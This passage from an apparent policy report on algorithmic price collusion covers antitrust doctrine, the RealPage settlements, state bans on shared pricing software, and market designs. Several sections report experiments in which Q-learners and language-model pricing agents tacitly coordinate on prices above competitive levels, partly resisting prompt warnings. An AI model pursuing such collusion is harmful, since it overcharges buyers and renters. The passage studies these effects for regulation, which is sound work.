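
### What the tests miss

The next table applies the same factors to a program that reads only its rivals' public prices. The entries for the hotels are the guests' allegations.

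| | Agri Stats' weekly reports | Atlantic City hotel software | Program that reads public prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 6 to 13 days | Current | Current |
| Detail | Narrow products, with rankings | Each hotel's prices and occupancy, visible to the program | Each rival's prices |
| Public? | No | No | Yes |
| Can buyers see it? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a firm give rivals private data? | Yes | Yes, through the vendor | No |
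| Agreement between competitors | To exchange data | To follow the vendor's prices | None |

The public-price program has data as fresh and detailed as any that worried the courts, but no competitor has handed it over and no one has agreed to anything, so Section 1 does not apply. US courts call similar conduct without an agreement *conscious parallelism*. In *Gibson*, the Ninth Circuit restated the rule that such conduct is lawful when it results from watching competitors and responding to market pressures. European law likewise lets a firm adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or seem likely to do.

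Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would therefore be lawful, since they saw only past prices and never communicated. The German petrol stations whose margins rose after both local competitors adopted pricing software probably broke no law either. The law has the same gap when a vendor uses only public prices to pursue its clients' joint profit. Clients who knowingly joined such a plan might still have formed an illegal agreement, but guests or tenants suing them could not cite an exchange of private data as evidence.

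If a real company's software negotiated with rivals by email, as the agents in the vending simulations did, its messages would reveal future prices, the kind of disclosure courts treat most severely. The defence that no employee had agreed to anything would seem weak in light of the Atlantic City opinion, which quotes a former head of the Federal Trade Commission as saying that if a man named Bob may not do something, an algorithm probably may not either. Bob in that example collects confidential plans and tells everyone what to charge. He would be doing nothing wrong if he only read the prices displayed in shops.

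### Arguments over extending the law to tacit collusion

Buyers lose the same amount whether sellers reach a high price by agreement or by watching each other. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has argued that the law should therefore focus on coordinated prices and their effects, and much less on how the sellers communicated. The present rule was also easier to accept when tacit collusion was difficult. The Third Circuit quotes an earlier Supreme Court opinion that described oligopolists as relying on "uncertain and ambiguous signals", but a program that reads every price all day faces less uncertainty.

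The best-known objection to outlawing tacit collusion came from the law professor Donald Turner in 1962. Turner argued that a court can order firms to stop meeting or exchanging reports, but it cannot sensibly order a seller to set prices as if it had no competitors. If the court named a lawful price, it would become a price regulator. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, arguing that sellers choose to collude tacitly and that punishment could deter them. Yet as a judge in 2015, he ruled for four mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages. He asked how a seller in their market was supposed to decide what to charge if tacit collusion were illegal.

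Turner's objection that a court would have to set prices is weaker when software does the pricing, because the court could forbid a particular pricing rule instead. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit programs that support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. An investigator can rerun a program's past decisions with one price changed, which is impossible with a human manager's decisions.

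Experiments suggest that tests for retaliatory price cuts would be hard to use in court. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested cut their prices both when a rival raised its price and when a rival lowered it, and even a seller that doesn't intend to punish a rival lowers its price somewhat when the rival does. A broad ban on responding to rivals would therefore prohibit ordinary competition, and sellers might avoid price cuts for fear that an expert would call them retaliation.

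A ban on punishing rivals would also miss some of the harm. Hansen and colleagues' programs reached high prices without seeing a rival, so they had nothing to punish. A rule based only on the price level would cover them, but outside a simulation a court would have to work out the competitive price from disputed cost and demand estimates. High prices can also result from scarce capacity, as landlords with full buildings point out.

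These problems seem serious enough to keep requiring an agreement for fines and prison sentences. They are weaker objections to a narrower civil rule that stops a firm from using a program after tests have shown that it punishes price cuts more severely than its own immediate profit would justify. The rule would have to require firms to keep old versions of their software and the data it received, so that investigators could run those tests.

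## Rules and market designs that limit what agents see

Retaliation is hard to distinguish from ordinary price competition, but a regulator does not need to tell them apart to limit the information a pricing program receives. The regulator can ban the use of certain data, ban software that rivals share, or change what a market publishes.

### Barring and ageing private data

The RealPage settlement of November 2025 sets unusually precise limits on the data that pricing software may use. These limits cover most of the US market for rent-setting software, since RealPage put its own share at 80% or more, according to the complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Federal Register, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes two stages. In *training*, RealPage builds models that predict, for example, whether a tenant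 will renew a lease. At *runtime*, the software applies those models to one building and recommends a rent.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data at runtime | The owner's own private data and public data only, with two exceptions |
| Private data in training | At least 12 months old, and not from a lease still in effect |
| Private rents in training | Barred, except in one model that predicts renewals from the rent offered |
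| Geography | Current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state; new ones may not distinguish areas within the country |
| Phone surveys of landlords | Banned |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must be able to set its own terms |
| Limits on price changes | Equal in both directions, and set by the landlord |

One exception lets RealPage keep using surveys from before 30 September 2024. The other applies to new buildings. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area.

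The rule on price limits makes the "guardrails" that the government had criticised symmetrical. Suppose the software calculates a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,600 for an apartment. Previously, it could recommend more than $1,600 but never less than $1,400. Now a landlord that lets it recommend 5% above the ceiling ($1,680) must also let it recommend 5% below the floor ($1,330).

The runtime rule probably matters more than the 12-month rule. Patient sellers can sustain high prices even if they discover price cuts very late, so a year's delay would do little if the software could still act on each rival's old rents. The runtime rule prevents that, and it also keeps the software from responding to a discount it could detect only in a rival's private records.

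But much remains visible. Under a later decree with one landlord, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, asking prices and concessions, such as a free month, count as public if a landlord gives them to a person who reasonably presents as a prospective renter. Data available only by paid subscription can also count as public. Signed rents and occupancy forecasts stay private.

Critics object that the settlement leaves the common program in place. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, told Common Dreams, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." Calder-Wang and Kim's results for LRO, which relied less on rivals' private data, give this view some support. One term does restrict the program itself, by barring RealPage from giving competing owners in the same area the same substitute data or demand curve when their buildings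 lack their own records.

The settlement may also not address a second cause of high rents. Software that estimates demand only from a building's own records can make the same error as Hansen and colleagues' simulated sellers. The software could correct this error by using public asking rents, but the settlement doesn't require that.

RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data has led to "lower rents, less vacancies". That may be true in slumps, when landlords with the software cut rents faster. Wang and Ye's experiment is another reason to be cautious about limiting shared demand data, though not about the ban on rivals' rents.

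### The cases still running

RealPage agreed to start following the terms before the court approved them. The judgment lasts seven years, or as little as four if the government decides it is no longer needed. A monitor serves for at least three years, and the government may inspect the software's code. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (*New limits for a rent algorithm*, San Mateo Daily Journal). In May 2026 the government was still defending the deal in court against a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

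Landlords have settled too. Greystar, one of the largest, is barred under its settlement from using pricing software that relies on competitors' sensitive data, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). A judge approved the settlement in March 2026. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

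The states did not join the federal settlement with RealPage. RealPage argued that the settlement had made their claims moot, but the court let the states pursue them against the company and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) dates that ruling to the week of 2 October. The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date.

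Renters' own lawsuits ended in October 2026, when a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). If the harm is close to the $105 million a month that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies, the settlements cover less than four months of it. The settlements also bar the attorneys general of the District and four states from seeking damages for the same residents, but they can still seek fines and injunctions, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

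### Banning or restricting the shared tool

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that target shared software even if it uses only public data.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. A company breaks the law only if it uses or distributes such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a case in state court, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help plaintiffs like the Atlantic City hotel guests, who had to find "plus factors" before they could see how the software worked.

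What counts as coercion is uncertain. A contract that required landlords to accept every recommendation presumably would, but it is much less clear whether a program coerces anyone by making recommendations easy to accept and tedious to reject.

New York went further, but only for housing. Its law bars landlords from setting rents with software that processes price or occupancy data collected from two or more landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms. RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts its freedom of speech. A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the law after finding the company "marginally" likely to win on that argument, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

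That ruling is preliminary, and another court could disagree. But it suggests a problem for legislators, because the First Amendment argument is probably strongest where a program only analyses public information and gives advice. Connecticut's ban, which took effect in January 2026, covers only software that uses competitors' non-public data. That should make it easier to defend, but the ban doesn't stop a vendor from using advertised rents to pursue its clients' joint profit.

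The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland has a ban in force and that two dozen states are considering others. Some of these laws may have little to do with what competitors know about each other. The article's opening example is the price of milk, and laws about grocery prices often deal with shops that charge different customers different amounts.

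Experiments give some support for limiting shared tools, since prices fell when researchers mixed different algorithms or paired Q-learners that had trained separately. But nobody has measured how an actual ban affects rents. A ban would also take away the forecasts that helped landlords cut rents in the 2008–2010 recession, and a large landlord could replace the shared tool with its own program, while a small one could not afford to.

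### Guidance for companies

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it interprets existing law. Under the guidelines, feeding rivals' sensitive data into a shared tool may be an illegal exchange of information, but firms may use software that reads genuinely public prices. Information is genuinely public only if customers can obtain it as cheaply as competitors can. This is a sensible test of access, but customers and competitors may still differ in how they use the information.

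In its March 2026 statement, the CMA warns companies that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told them that it does. Vendors can also be liable. Companies face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, and the CMA pays informants up to £250,000. It also offers leniency to companies that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

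For language models, the statement advises companies to test how an agent responds to different wording in its prompt and to consider adding an explicit instruction not to collude. Such instructions can have odd effects. Keppo and colleagues' agents, when given one, cut their prices almost to cost, but only where both sellers saw the same data.

The US Justice Department gave similar advice in September 2026. Daniel Glad, its acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, told companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go" and whether a tool pools competitors' private information. Morrison Foerster reports that Glad also called a company's AI review inadequate if it covers privacy and security but not antitrust.

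American companies want more precise limits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Several antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked the agencies to restore "safe harbours", conditions under which they will not normally challenge an exchange of information. One wanted to revive a 1996 health-care statement that companies in many industries relied on until the agencies withdrew it in 2023.

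| | 1996 health-care statement | Agri Stats settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average |
| Fewest firms behind an average | 5 | 3 |
| Largest share from one firm | 25% | 70% |

The 1996 safe harbour was considerably stricter than the settlement that ended the Agri Stats case. If a firm that supplies 20% of the data subtracts its own figures from the average, its largest rival can account for at most 31% of the remaining data under the 1996 limits, but up to 87.5% under the settlement. If the agencies bring back safe harbours, the limits on the number of firms and their shares deserve more attention than the age of the data.

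This guidance mainly concerns private data and agreements, so a company can follow all of it and still run a program that reads public prices and punishes every price cut by a competitor.

### Changing what the market publishes

A government that runs a price database or an electricity auction can decide what competitors learn from it. It can delay publication, publish only averages or remove names.

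Delaying the publication of prices is a weak safeguard unless the delay is very long. Danish concrete prices rose even though the authorities published them about three months late. Publishing only average prices hides more, if enough sellers contribute. If one of five sellers in the standard test market cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the average falls by about 0.05, which rivals could easily mistake for noise. With two sellers, each can work out the other's exact price from the average. Removing sellers' names helps least when there are few sellers, as in Alberta.

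These methods suit discounts, bids and sales records but not shop prices, because buyers cannot compare shops using prices that are three months old or averaged together.

For shop prices, a government can instead try to make the data more useful to buyers than to sellers, as Italy did with its motorway signs. Austria's official fuel-price website shows prices only for the cheapest stations in an area. Being listed gives a station free publicity, which makes undercutting more rewarding. But rivals can also spot price cuts more easily, so the design works only if enough drivers use the site.

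Austria has also restricted price increases. From January 2011, petrol stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but could cut them at any time. The rule has two opposite effects on collusion:

- A station that cuts its price at one o'clock must keep the lower price until the next day. Undercutting is therefore more expensive to try, but so is punishing a rival.
- A station that raises its price at noon can cut it again within minutes if nobody follows. Testing an increase stays cheap, and every station knows exactly when the others will move.

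The economists Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Heimeshoff reported in 2012 that fuel prices fell after Austria first limited stations to one price increase a day, while a Western Australian rule that fixed prices for 24 hours had no clear effect. The Austrian result is encouraging, but it predates self-learning pricing software. The Australian experience is also a warning, because Perth's stations took years to learn to coordinate under their rule.

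### Changing the agent's information interface

Another option for language-model agents is to limit the market data in their prompts. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed, aggregated or summarised market data instead of raw histories of rivals' prices. Such changes lowered prices in their tests, but the researchers add that these limits would not guarantee competitive prices.

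Limiting what agents see is difficult mainly because a platform has to show prices to shoppers. A seller's program can read the same pages, save the prices and build the full history the platform withheld. The Melbourne petrol data service had to send people to read Coles's prices, but software can do this online at almost no cost. Shortening the history would not help either, since five periods of raw prices were enough to keep prices high.

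A rule could apply to the seller instead of the platform and forbid it to put rivals' raw price histories into the agent's prompt. To enforce this, an investigator would need records of what information the agent had when it set a price. Bichler and colleagues propose that companies log the model version, the prompt, the data and memory the agent received, its recommended price, how the system drew that price and any human changes to it. They also propose varying the market and the opponents in tests, since a model that competes in one setting may not compete in another.

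A rule that changes only some sellers' prompts may achieve little. In single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, two sellers of identical products saw each other's prices, but one had the full history and the other had a summary. Without step-by-step reasoning, both charged the price ceiling of 0.36 in almost every period. With moderate reasoning, the market price was still 0.34, more than three times the unit cost.

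The rule could even backfire for some simple algorithms, because full-information learners need rivals' prices, or the minimum winning bid in an auction, to reach competitive prices quickly. A regulator would therefore need to know what kind of agent most sellers use before deciding what information to hide.

### Penalties and an extra seller

Some remedies don't change what the agents can see. Garra compared three of them using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the standard test market, with both sellers seeing each other's prices throughout. Each version ran seven times with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and seven times with their undercutting prompt.

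| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price index | Runs above the competitive benchmark | Price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The warning to agents that somebody was monitoring the market lowered prices, but prices stayed above the competitive benchmark in most runs with the profit prompt.

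The second remedy subtracted a penalty from each seller's profit. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the market's price level. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned less than before. Their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. In the last 50 periods, the penalty averaged 4.7% of profit with the profit prompt, because prices had already fallen.

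This result is promising, but real damages work differently. The simulated regulator calculated the penalty from the competitive and monopoly prices, which outsiders seldom know in a real market. It also charged the penalty immediately, whereas renters who first sued RealPage in 2022 did not get their settlements approved until 2026. An agent that sees only its last 100 periods could not connect a penalty with prices from four years earlier. The company that owns the agent could make that connection, so damages would probably have to work by influencing the people who choose the software.

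The third remedy added a seller that picked random prices around 1.47 and never responded to the others. The competitive benchmark fell to about 1.38, and the two language model agents charged less than that. Ordinary competition from a new seller explains less than a quarter of the drop in their prices from 1.73, if the change in the benchmark is a fair guide. Most of the rest probably happened because the agents failed to keep prices high alongside a seller that didn't respond to them.

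The index of −0.37 makes the result look more extreme than it is. With the random seller in the market, the competitive and monopoly benchmarks lie less than 0.2 apart, and the agents' price was only about 4% below the competitive benchmark. Garra acknowledges that adding a real competitor is a much bigger step than regulating existing competitors. The tests also used one model and few runs, so the ranking of the remedies is tentative.

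### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

An online platform can make price cuts more rewarding by changing which sellers it shows. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies display rules that do this, using theory and Q-learning simulations.

Under the simplest rule, buyers see only the cheaper seller. The table shows the rule's calculated effect in the standard test market, with buyers' surplus given per 100 potential customers.

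| | Both sellers shown | Only the cheaper one shown |
|---|---|---|
| Price if sellers compete | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Price if sellers collude | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Buyers' surplus if sellers compete | 71.5 | 100.5 |
| Buyers' surplus if sellers collude | 32.7 | 29.1 |

The rule is excellent for buyers if the sellers compete. But it makes collusion only slightly harder, because it also makes the price war that follows a price cut harsher. If the sellers keep colluding, buyers are worse off than before, since they pay nearly as much and have one product to choose from instead of two.

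A rule that also considers past prices can prevent this by protecting a seller from punishment after it undercuts its rival. Suppose the seller that undercuts keeps the only place on the page until the rival's price is at least 0.30 below its own. It can then charge just under 1.30 indefinitely, because the rival would have to sell below its cost of 1.00 to displace it. That earns the seller 0.283 per period, slightly more than its 0.276 share of the collusive profit. Undercutting is therefore more profitable than colluding, however patient the sellers are. Buyers would see only one product, at about 1.30, but they would be about as well off as with two products at the competitive price of 1.47.

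In theory, steering could help buyers even when infinitely patient sellers try to collude. In the study's simulations with Q-learners, the gains could depend on rules that were based on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally.

Steering does not depend on hiding prices, so scraping does not defeat it, and the platform does not have to know sellers' costs. But the unequal treatment may be hard to defend, because the protected seller keeps its place even when a rival's price is slightly lower, and a newcomer has to undercut it by a wide margin. A platform that earns a commission may also prefer higher prices, unless lower ones bring in enough extra sales. Steering works only where a platform controls what buyers see, so it cannot be used for petrol stations or for landlords that advertise on their own websites.
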